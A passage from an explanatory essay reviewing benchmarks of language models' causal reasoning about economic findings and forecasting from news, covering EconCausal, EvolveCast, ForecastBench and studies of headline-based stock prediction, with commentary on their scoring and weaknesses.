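The second task gives the model a related study before the question. For example, the prompt might describe how a higher minimum wage reduced employment in another state, then ask about New Jersey. The model has to decide whether the two settings differ enough to reverse the effect. The third task is the same, except that the prompt gives the wrong direction for the related study's effect without warning the model. For example, it might describe employment in the other state as rising when the study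 found that it fell.

Lee and colleagues built the pairs for these tasks from papers on the same subject, one of which cited the other. A program ranked the papers' findings by similarity of wording, then GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, judged whether the causes and outcomes were comparable and accepted 415 pairs. Three economists checked ten candidate pairs, and their majority verdict matched the model's on eight. The single-finding task has 1,807 questions, and the false-sign task has 1,245, because each pair appears once with each of the three wrong answers.

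### Scores on single findings

Lee and colleagues tested 19 models, none newer than early 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate on single findings in economics, at 83.9 per cent, compared with an average of 69.0 per cent for all 19 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on those in finance, at 83.1 per cent, compared with an average of 67.5 per cent.

Random guessing among four answers would score 25 per cent, but a much better strategy is available to a model that understands nothing. Besides accuracy, Lee and colleagues report a measure called macro-F1. For each of the four answers, let P be the share of the model's uses of that answer that are correct, and R the share of the questions with that answer that it gets right. The score for that answer is

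F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over the four answers. If 57 per cent of the findings are positive, a model that always answers "positive" has P = 0.57 and R = 1 for that answer, which gives about 0.73. It scores zero on the other three, so its macro-F1 is about 0.18. The smallest model in the test, Llama 3.2 1B, got 57.0 per cent of the economics questions right with a macro-F1 of 0.183. It almost certainly answered "positive" to nearly everything, and 57 per cent is what that strategy earns.

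Lee and colleagues use a different baseline, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the words in the question. It scored only 46.5 per cent in economics and 47.3 in finance, so they conclude that word associations alone can't explain the models' scores. This is weak support for the conclusion, which may still be right, because the classifier does worse than always answering "positive". The best models still beat that fixed answer by a large margin, about 27 points.

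*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports similar results from a separate test. Models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and 78 per cent of their predictions were right. Accuracy varied widely and was lowest on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Lee and colleagues also removed the context from the single-finding questions and added "unknown" as an option. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "unknown" to only 6.8 per cent of the economics questions and 9.4 per cent of the finance questions. Some causes and outcomes suggest a direction without context, but the minimum wage and employment do not, and EconCausal is based on the premise that the setting can reverse an effect.

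### When a related study points the other way

In 291 of the 415 pairs, the related study and the target study found the same sign. A model that always copied the sign it was shown would therefore score 70.12 per cent overall, not far below the models' average of 74.75. The score on the 124 pairs whose signs differ is needed to tell a model that reasons about the two settings from one that repeats the example, because copying scores zero on those pairs.

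The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The "signs agree" column and the last figure in the bottom row are calculated from Lee and colleagues' results.

| Model | All pairs | Signs agree | Signs differ | False sign shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 94.8 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 96.6 | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
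| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 89.3 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.4 | 96.9 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Average of all 19 | 74.75 | 87.7 | 44.27 | 58.7 |
| Copying the shown sign | 70.12 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about two points apart when the signs agree and 52 points apart when the signs differ. The second kind of case is the concern for someone who wants to know whether a policy that worked in one country will work in another. Loose matching does not fully explain why these cases are harder, because on the 170 most comparable pairs the commercial models still averaged 46.4 per cent where the signs differed, compared with 75.9 per cent overall.

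The misleading example explains only part of the fall to 44.27 per cent. When the models answered the same 124 questions without seeing another study, they averaged about 56 per cent, which is 11.54 points higher. The questions are hard even without the example, perhaps because a finding that departs from related work is often surprising. Including the example raised the share of answers that wrongly repeated its sign by 15.92 points.

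It is reasonable to rely on the example, because the related study has the same sign as the target 70 per cent of the time. Even a sensible forecaster would therefore get some of the mismatched cases wrong. Relying on the example is even more reasonable in the false-sign task, where the model has no reason to suspect that the report is wrong. Changing only the false sign in the prompt altered at least one answer in 48.8 per cent of cases.

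One response from GPT-5.2 gives a reason to doubt the models' explanations. The prompt included a false report that a study had found that higher government spending reduced output. GPT-5.2 still predicted correctly that output would rise in the target study. It then gave a plausible explanation for the misreported result, attributing it to the first study's assumptions about monetary policy.

### Predicting no effect

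The models' accuracy depends heavily on which answer is correct. These are averages over the 19 models, in per cent:

| Task | Positive | Negative | Mixed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single findings, economics | 80.26 | 66.18 | 13.68 | 18.09 |
| Single findings, finance | 80.63 | 64.53 | 24.85 | 10.02 |
| With a related study | 83.49 | 72.57 | 49.12 | 24.36 |
| With a false sign | 65.93 | 52.79 | 53.22 | 24.19 |
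| Average of the four rows | 77.58 | 64.02 | 35.22 | 19.16 |

When a study found no significant effect, the models predicted this less than one time in five. The first two rows are most relevant to someone asking about a new event, because there is usually no comparable study to consult. In those rows, the figures for "none" are 18 and 10 per cent.

This is partly reasonable. The prompt asks for the most likely answer, and judging from the accuracy on each answer, "none" and "mixed" together seem to be correct for only 10 to 15 per cent of the single-finding questions. A forecaster who thought every effect had a 10 per cent chance of being absent would be right never to answer "none", but would also be fairly unsure. On the finance questions whose answer was "none", however, GPT-4o's confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points, so it was close to certain of effects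 that the studies did not find.

A study can also find no significant effect when there is a real one. Suppose a study estimates that a training scheme raised earnings by 2 per cent, with a margin of error of 3 points either way. EconCausal counts that result as "none". A study of four times as many people would halve the margin, and the same 2 per cent estimate would then count as "positive". To get such questions right, a model has to guess how precise the study was as well as what the scheme did.

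Even so, the problem is serious in practice. Suppose a model is asked about 100 possible consequences of a new tax, and a good study would detect 25 rises, 25 falls and no effect in the other 50 cases. At the single-finding rates for economics, the model would get about 37 of the 50 real effects right. It would recognise only about 9 of the 50 absent ones and report a change for the other 41, so its false alarms would outnumber the real effects it got right. The balance could be worse for a real event, because most things don't change in response to it. A model asked in turn about hotel bookings, bus fares and unemployment in Milan after Messi's transfer will probably predict a rise or fall in each.

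ELKEN could not show this clearly, because "no significant effect" seems to be the right answer to few of its in-scope questions. EconCausal includes questions about outcomes that someone had good reason to expect would change but that did not.

### Three economists on the same questions

The three economists who had checked the data came back more than eight months later to answer ten questions per task, with the same information as the models. Their accuracy and that of the 12 commercial models on those questions, in per cent, were:

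| Task | Economists | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Single findings, economics | 35.6 | 55.8 |
| Single findings, finance | 70.0 | 91.7 |
| With a related study | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| The same, signs differ | 47.2 | 36.3 |
| With a false sign | 23.3 | 50.3 |

The economists did better on pairs whose signs differ, where common sense about settings should help most. But each row is based on at most 30 answers, and the "signs differ" row on only some of those, so an 11-point lead could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues present the comparison as a rough reference and don't rank people against models.

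In the last row, the economists saw a false report of a related study and mostly got the target wrong. On the five questions they all answered, they agreed only 33 per cent of the time. People who trust the literature will be misled when someone misreports it. A model's higher score here could mean that it reasons better about the target setting or that it already knows what the target study found.

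### Findings that favour the market or the state

A wrong prediction about the minimum wage is likely to match what one political side would expect. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' errors on such questions favour one side. For each of EconCausal's 10,490 findings, they asked four models what effect a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The models did not see the study's result. The models' majority answers for the two sides differed on 1,056 findings. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications, and each accepted more than 93 per cent.

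In 878 of the contested cases, the study's finding matched one side's expectation, with 507 matching the pro-intervention side and 371 the pro-market side. Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the finding matched the pro-intervention side. The commercial models averaged 72.5 per cent on those findings and 64.1 per cent on the pro-market ones, a gap of 8.5 points before rounding. The open models averaged 66.1 and 51.9 per cent, a gap of 14.2 points. Qwen3 8B had the widest gap, at 20.3 points.

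The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (by 3.3 points), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.4), which did better on pro-market findings. The gap also varied by subject, from 1.0 point in trade to 14.7 in welfare and 20.2 in healthcare.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because pro-market findings are harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then matched findings from the two sides by subject and difficulty, leaving 352 on each side. The average gap over all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5, and the same 17 models still favoured intervention. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model's rating is a crude measure of difficulty.

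The models' general preference for answering "positive" might also explain why they do better on pro-intervention findings. If those findings are more often positive, a model with no political leaning would still do better on them. Lee and colleagues added the sign of the finding to a regression that already controlled for the model, the subject and the difficulty. The advantage of pro-intervention findings fell by about a tenth, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for them.

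The hardest objection to answer is that the models' lean towards intervention may reflect how published findings usually turn out, rather than political bias. Of the 878 findings, 57.7 per cent favour intervention, and when the models' predictions matched one side or the other, they matched the pro-intervention side 59.5 per cent of the time. A forecaster with no political bias who had learned this pattern would lean towards intervention when unsure, and so would be more accurate on the pro-intervention findings. Matching for difficulty doesn't remove this explanation, because a model that had learned the pattern would still lean the same way on an evenly balanced set of questions.

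Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published record may itself be slanted, since economists choose what to study and journals choose what to print, and they don't attribute the gap to ideological preference alone. The New Jersey dispute shows that the answer can depend heavily on which study supplies it. Card and Krueger's first paper would count as a pro-intervention finding and Neumark and Wascher's as a pro-market one, although both describe how the same restaurants responded to the same law.

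The gap appears early in training. Qwen3 14B had a gap of 11.5 points before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 16.4 points afterwards. Showing a model one example of a pro-market or pro-intervention finding did not reliably correct the gap. Under either explanation, the 17 models' predictions are less dependable when the correct answer favours the market.

### Whether the models had read the papers

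A model may answer correctly because it has memorised the paper, a problem that also affects tests on past share prices. Lee and colleagues gave the models 68 single-finding questions and asked them to identify the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 77.9 per cent of the questions, Gemini 3 Flash for 58.8, Claude Opus 4.6 for 26.5 and GPT-5.2 for 7.4. The open models averaged 0.6 per cent.

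Within each model, recognising a paper was not clearly linked to predicting its finding correctly. Models also did no better on frequently cited papers. This is some evidence that the models were not simply recalling findings, but it is weak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed to identify only 15 of the 68 papers, too few for a good comparison. A model can also learn a finding without being able to identify its source. The model that best resisted a misleading example, at 80.6 per cent, was also the best at recognising papers.

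Lee and colleagues assembled 101 more pairs, which offer a better test because the target papers came out after August 2025. The 19 models averaged 72.2 per cent on these pairs, compared with 74.75 on the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6 to 82.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.3 to 84.2.

Qwen3 8B's result makes the small average fall less reassuring. The model did little more than copy the shown sign on the original pairs, and its score rose from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent on the new ones. If it was still copying, the related study must have had the right sign in about 80 per cent of the new pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.2 per cent would be barely better than copying. Scores for the new pairs whose signs differ would show whether Gemini's resistance to misleading examples extends to papers it can't have read, but Lee and colleagues give only overall scores for this set.

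### Results that journals rarely publish

EconCausal draws on eight of the most selective economics journals, and studies with null results have trouble getting into such journals. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) asked economists to evaluate descriptions of studies that differed in whether the result was null. The economists rated the null-result studies as less publishable, less important and lower in quality, even when the sample size and precision were the same. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. About 500 people took part, according to a University of Copenhagen summary (2023).

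The extraction process probably reduced the number of null results further. Its instructions define a causal claim as one in which the authors argue that a change in one thing causes a change in another, and the filter favours claims that the authors emphasise. Many null results do not fit that definition and are not emphasised.

Models learn from a literature that mostly reports effects, and EconCausal tests them on the same literature, where expecting an effect is usually right. The 84 per cent that the best models reach on single findings is therefore a poor guide to how they would do on a random sample of policies or news events, which would include many more with no measurable effect.

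Nobody has yet established how much of the models' tendency to avoid the answer "none" comes from their training text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes an experiment that would help. A model would read the starting details of several hundred completed clinical trials and estimate each one's chance of success. Researchers would then compare the estimates with the results, including the failures. The paper predicts that models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

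Economists can get closer to an unfiltered sample by using research plans registered before the results were known. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) finds that language models' forecasts from such plans, made without internet access, are generally very accurate. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict, which is a better sign than GPT-4o's confidence on EconCausal. The sample still leaves out plans whose results nobody reported.

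The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasting study measures how far a prediction is from the estimated effect. If a model forecasts a rise of 1 per cent and the estimate is a rise of half a per cent that is not statistically significant, the forecast is very close. On EconCausal, the same model would answer "positive" and be wrong.

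## EvolveCast: how models revise forecasts after reading news

The studies behind EconCausal were finished, so every question had a published answer. News more often concerns something undecided, where a headline makes a future event somewhat more or less likely. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025; revised 2026) introduces EvolveCast, a test for this situation. Its questions come from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. One is whether the US Senate will weaken or eliminate the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up a bill, before January 2029. Metaculus combines the submissions into a community forecast and keeps updating it, leaving a record of what forecasters thought on each date.

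EvolveCast has 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, all drawn from yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts. A model first gives a probability from the question alone, then gives another with the news item in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues judge the change in the model's probability against the change in the community forecast between the same two dates, not against the eventual outcome.

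### Scoring the direction of a revision

Let p₀ and pₜ be the model's probabilities before and after the news, and h₀ and hₜ the community's. The two changes are

Δp = pₜ − p₀ and Δh = hₜ − h₀

Each change is labeled "up" if it is above a threshold ε, "down" if it is below −ε, and "still" otherwise. Directional accuracy is the share of pairs in which the two labels match.

If the forecasters go from 60 to 65 per cent and the model goes from 60 to 55, Δh is +0.05 and Δp is −0.05. The labels are "up" and "down", so the model gets no credit for this pair. A model that went from 60 to 95 would get full credit, because the measure ignores the size of the change. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report the squared difference between the two changes, which here is 0.01 for the model that moved the wrong way, 0.0025 for one that stayed at 60, and 0.09 for one that went to 95.

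EvolveCast tested three small models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. The table gives directional accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the prompt included all the earlier news items as well as the latest.

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Reasoning version, all earlier news |
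|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.0 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 8B | 22.0 | 33.6 | 30.1 |

Random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time. With a single news item, four of the six models did worse than that, and the best did two points better. Those four would also have done better by always giving the most common label, which must cover at least a third of the pairs.

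The models did better when Yuan and colleagues asked them directly whether the news should make the forecast go up, go down or stay still. The reasoning version of Qwen 7B matched the forecasters 46.8 per cent of the time, and that of Llama 8B 49.2 per cent. This is the simplest test of directional prediction, and both results are clearly above chance. But the abstract's claim that models "often track the correct update direction" is generous, since the best figure in the paper is just under half.

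### How a correct revision can count as wrong

Some of these low scores probably result from how Yuan and colleagues built the test. They used new comments on each Metaculus question to find moments when something had happened. For each comment, they searched Google for articles from the week before and kept the one worded most like the comment. The model saw only the article's title and headline. A comment may be about something other than news, such as how to interpret the question's rules, and the closest article may not be what led forecasters to change their predictions.

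A bigger problem is that EvolveCast measures the community's change from the day the question opened to the day of the news item, which could be months later. Suppose a question opens at 30 per cent in January and falls to 10 per cent by May after a series of setbacks, then a favourable headline in June lifts it to 12. The reference answer for that headline is "down", because 12 is below 30, so a model that reads the headline correctly and answers "up" is marked wrong.

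For probabilities stated in words, Yuan and colleagues set ε to zero. A community forecast that drifts from 60 to 61 per cent therefore counts as a move up, and a model that leaves its forecast unchanged gets the pair wrong. The models had to answer in whole numbers from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), so a model at 6 can't express a rise from 60 to 65 per cent, and a model already at 10 can't go up at all.

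If people forecast on a fine scale and models on a coarse one, a model could score below chance even if it were good at judging which way a forecast should move. Suppose the community forecast changed in 85 per cent of pairs and a model kept the same number in 60 per cent, regardless of whether the community forecast had changed. The model would score 26 per cent if it revised in random directions, and only 43 per cent if it matched the community's direction whenever both moved.

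Yuan and colleagues also tried a threshold of five percentage points on probabilities taken from inside the models, but the scores were no better, at 21 to 34 per cent. This suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. However, as the paper describes it, this second measure records a model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a switch from a confident "no" to an equally confident "yes" would count as no change.

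There is also something odd about the human figures. The paper converts the community's probability P into a score with the formula

h = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A community forecast of 100 per cent becomes 0.73, and the rise from 60 to 65 per cent shrinks to 2.8 points. This makes it hard to compare the size of human and model revisions. The paper also describes P as the probability of "the correct outcome". Taken literally, that would reverse the direction of the human change on every question whose answer turned out to be no, while the models always gave the probability of yes. It may just be loose wording, but if the code does the same, many correct revisions count as errors.

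Formatting may explain part of the gap between the ordinary and the reasoning versions, because Yuan and colleagues gave the lowest possible score to answers that did not follow the required format.

### Direction when the evidence is clear

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, criticises EvolveCast for not controlling whether its news makes the forecast outcome more or less likely, and for concluding that models revise too little without directly comparing the size of their revisions with people's. Jhang's own experiment uses everyday scenes instead of news. Each scene supports a conclusion and comes with two extra sentences, one that annotators judged to strengthen the conclusion and one to weaken it. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain until one hears that a water-splashing festival is under way nearby. Cui and colleagues call this kind of extra information a defeater.

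Jhang tested 15 model configurations on 120 or 240 scenes each, and took half the difference between a model's probability after the strengthening sentence and after the weakening one. The average was positive in all 15 configurations, ranging from 16.1 to 28.9 points. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as well as Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which are about the same size as the larger models in EvolveCast.

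Small models can therefore tell which direction a sentence points when the direction is clear. This task is much easier than EvolveCast, since every sentence has a direction and "still" is never right. The scenes come from a collection published in 2020, which the models may have seen in training, and an average can look good even when many individual moves are wrong. But I think noisy pairing and coarse measurement explain much of the gap between these results and EvolveCast's 22 to 35 per cent.

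### When more news makes forecasts worse

Noisy pairing is a less convincing explanation for the results in the last column of the EvolveCast table. There, the community's change covers the whole period since the question opened, so a model that reads all the news from that period has a fairer chance of matching it. Yet the two larger reasoning models lost about three points each. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly for the direction of the change, the Llama model fell from 49.2 to 43.9 per cent. With more news items in the prompt, the larger models more often answered "up" when the forecasters had not changed their forecasts.

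Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar upward shift when they scored forecasts against real outcomes. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary 7B model in EvolveCast, 500 questions about events, only 15 per cent of which happened. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. With retrieved news, the model's average forecast rose from 33 to 49 per cent and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, the score for answering 50 per cent to every question.

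The news slightly improved the model's ability to rank likelier events above less likely ones, but the model seemed to treat nearly any coverage as a reason to expect the event. This resembles the reluctance to predict "no effect" in EconCausal. Reporters write about mergers that might happen and seldom about ones that nobody is considering, so readers have to allow for this selection. A prompt to consider base rates and discount speculation, together with a stricter filter on articles, improved the score to 0.184, which was still worse than with no news.

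In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested the larger models GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They took 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six categories, and ran every model both without news and with up to ten news snippets dated before the question was created. The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, with averages calculated from their figures.

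| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |

News helped the models on finance and sports and hurt them on entertainment and technology. With 25 questions per category, one answer changes accuracy by four percentage points, so most changes for a single model could be due to chance. Still, GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not get worse in any category. Over all 150 questions, it went from 94 right answers to 99, while each of the other three lost between three and six.

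Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and describe three ways in which news led to errors. One is that the models gave too much weight to recent events. For example, a model without news correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but it reversed its prediction when given news of record highs and optimistic strategists. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because the model's confidence in the new prediction was only 0.54, and news that an index is near a record is a good reason to think it more likely to pass a slightly higher mark.

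Believing rumours is a clearer fault. One model was confident that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150 per cent by the end of June. It changed its answer to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", even though the rise still had to become policy before the deadline. Jhang's experiment suggests that models make some allowance for anonymous hearsay, though a modest one. Introducing a sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned reduced the average revision by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations.

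The third fault was misreading a term. A model was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, it took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly said yes. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model took MATS to mean the show and changed its answer to no. This revision was wrong whatever the outcome, because the news was irrelevant to the question.

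### How well current systems forecast

Yuan and colleagues tested small models in EvolveCast, and the best forecasting systems are now far stronger. The usual benchmark is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, or are generated from data series such as share prices. It compares systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

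In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

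*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest, a lead that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Part of the improvement comes from training on outcomes. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Jeen, Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic describe training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" The model read material that research agents had collected on each question and gave a forecast, and the training rewarded good Brier scores. On a scale where 0 means answering 50 per cent to everything and 100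 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models they tested.

They also trained a version without the research material or the accompanying forecasting tools. It gained three points instead of seven and never reached the fully equipped model's starting level. The material evidently helped a great deal, so a capable model can get more from news than the small models in EvolveCast did. But the model read everything at once and made a single forecast, and the reward did not depend on how it would have revised an earlier one.

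In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) has the model revise its forecast after each search by rewriting a short record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model can take up to ten steps, and Murphy averages five independent runs. Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. Keeping the record added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no measurable effect for GPT-5.4.

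The record resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but the model chooses each new number by judgment. Murphy also tried applying the rule itself. In its usual form,

new log-odds = old log-odds + α × Σ λₜ

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and λₜ measures how much more typical the t-th piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. The factor α reduces the total to allow for evidence that repeats itself. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the typicality ratings, and the arithmetic did the rest. On 80 questions the best version scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the model's own judgment and 63.1 for making no update at all.

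Murphy had also asked the model for λₜ directly, and the answers were "frequently wrong-signed", meaning the model took evidence to point the wrong way. EvolveCast tests for this same error, and here it appeared in a much more capable model. The same model could still contribute to accurate forecasts when it was free to weigh everything together.

### Accurate forecasts without correct revisions

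Suppose the evidence supports a 50 per cent chance of an interest-rate cut, and a central banker's hint at one then raises the reasonable forecast to 70 per cent. One model goes from 50 to 70. Another starts at 90, treats the hint as evidence against a cut, and drops to 70. Their final forecasts are the same, so they get the same score whether or not the cut happens, even though only the first model revised its forecast in the right direction.

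In one of Murphy's examples, the model took an irregular path to a good forecast. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it didn't. In one run the model started at 50 per cent, fell to 5 after its first search and jumped to 65 after finding the president's order to rename the gulf. It stayed at 65 for several more searches, including one that showed that the site used fixed map images, which are slow to change. Then, with no new evidence, it submitted 28 per cent. This was the lowest forecast of the five runs and so the most accurate, but the model responded to the decisive fact about the map images only after a delay.

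Lu and Zhang compare scores with and without a news item over many questions, which tests whether revisions improve forecasts on average. This comparison can't establish which revisions were right, because a few large improvements can outweigh many small errors.

A system can also appear to revise its forecasts sensibly after every event without inferring anything, by copying a market price that already reflects the news. According to Murphy, the leading ForecastBench systems in that comparison, including Cassi's, all received the crowd's estimate on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises the same concern. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026, 442 did worse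 than the price they were given, and none beat it convincingly after correction for the number of comparisons.

The questions generated from data series have no market price to copy, so copying can't explain how AI systems had matched superforecasters on them by May 2026. But forecasters can do well on many of these questions by looking up past figures and extending a trend, which is different from working out what an event will change.

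Consistency between forecasts gives another view of revision. If A and B are two possible events, a forecaster's probabilities should satisfy

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning whether B happened, weighted by how likely each answer is. If learning that B happened would raise the forecast, learning that it didn't must lower it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 models on forecasting questions made from daily news. *OpenForecaster*, an account of that work, reports that violations of this averaging rule fell by 18 per cent after training. Violations of a simpler rule, that an event can't be likelier than something it implies, fell by 67 per cent, but violations of a third, that the chances of an event and of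 its opposite must add up to one, rose by 46 per cent.

The forecasts most similar to event edits are conditional ones, which estimate how one event would change the probability of another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute told Alexander that current systems are probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they are preparing a benchmark to test this.

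Even a perfect conditional forecast may not isolate what an event causes. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, a forecast that assumes its victory will correctly expect a weak economy, even though the victory didn't cause it. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure the difference between what an event predicts and what it causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times. This gives them a reference answer for the effect of a single event, which real news stories can't provide.

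## Predicting market reactions to news

Market prices are a dated record of how traders responded to each piece of news. Two tests take their reference answers from prices, much as EvolveCast takes them from revisions by human forecasters. In one, the model judges whether a headline is good or bad for a company's shares, and in the other, it predicts how the day's news will move the price of a bet on a future event.

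### Headlines and share prices

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 a headline and a company's name. They told it to act as a financial expert and judge whether the headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. GPT-4 had to answer YES for good news, NO for bad news or UNKNOWN if uncertain, then explain its answer in one sentence. It had no option for news that wouldn't affect the price.

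The latest version of the study, from October 2025, covers 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies. About two-thirds are press releases and the rest news articles. The headlines date from October 2021 to May 2024, and this version of GPT-4 was trained on data up to September 2021. Lopez-Lira and Tang left out headlines that only reported a rise or fall in the share price.

A December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had stopped pursuing its rival Humana and planned to buy back a large amount of its own shares. A commercial program for rating news scored this as favourable to Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders might have lost the chance to sell at a premium. The headline doesn't mention that bidders usually pay more than the market price or that hopes of a bid push the price up beforehand, so a reader has to know both to reach that answer.

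Most of the headlines came out while the stock market was closed. For these, Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the first reaction from the previous closing price to the next opening price, and the later drift from that opening to that day's close. Companies whose news GPT-4 classified as good opened 1.27 per cent higher on average, and those whose news it classified as bad opened 1.79 per cent lower. By the close, the first group had gained another 0.08 per cent and the second had lost another 0.26 per cent.

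A hypothetical portfolio that bought the first group and bet against the second would have gained from the initial reaction on 93.3 per cent of days and from the drift on 58.1 per cent. Investors could have profited only from the drift, because the initial reaction was over by the time they could trade at the opening price.

GPT-4 did best on news about earnings and revenue, where the first reaction averaged 3.4 per cent in the direction it predicted. Many of those headlines include information that a model would otherwise have to infer. For example, one reports that Burlington Stores earned 98 cents a share, against 43 cents a year earlier, and beat the analysts' forecast of 97 cents, so a model doesn't have to work out what investors had expected.

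Headlines about executive appointments give no such help. When GPT-4 judged one to be good or bad news, it chose good about 19 times in 20. The published averages imply that shares rose by only about 0.02 per cent by the end of the day when it chose good, and fell by about 4 per cent in the few cases when it chose bad. GPT-4 could evidently recognise a damaging appointment, but most of its positive answers concerned news that investors ignored. It was not offered "no effect" as an answer, but the models in EconCausal were, and they were reluctant to choose it.

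### Why a real edge leaves single predictions uncertain

The 93 per cent figure is the share of days on which the combined portfolio made money, which is a poor measure of how often GPT-4 was right about a single headline. On an average day, the portfolio held 69 companies with good news and 20 with bad news. If a model made 89 independent predictions a day, each with a 58 per cent chance of being right, most of its predictions would be right on about 94 per cent of days. Price moves differ in size and are partly related, so GPT-4's accuracy per headline may well have been higher than 58 per cent, but it need not have been close to 93 per cent.

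The drift shows the difference between an average and a single case more starkly. Among the smallest third of companies, shares with bad news fell by a further 0.70 per cent on average after the market opened. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around that average, was 7.10 per cent. If the results followed a bell curve, the chance that any one of these shares fell would be

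Φ(0.70 / 7.10) ≈ 0.54

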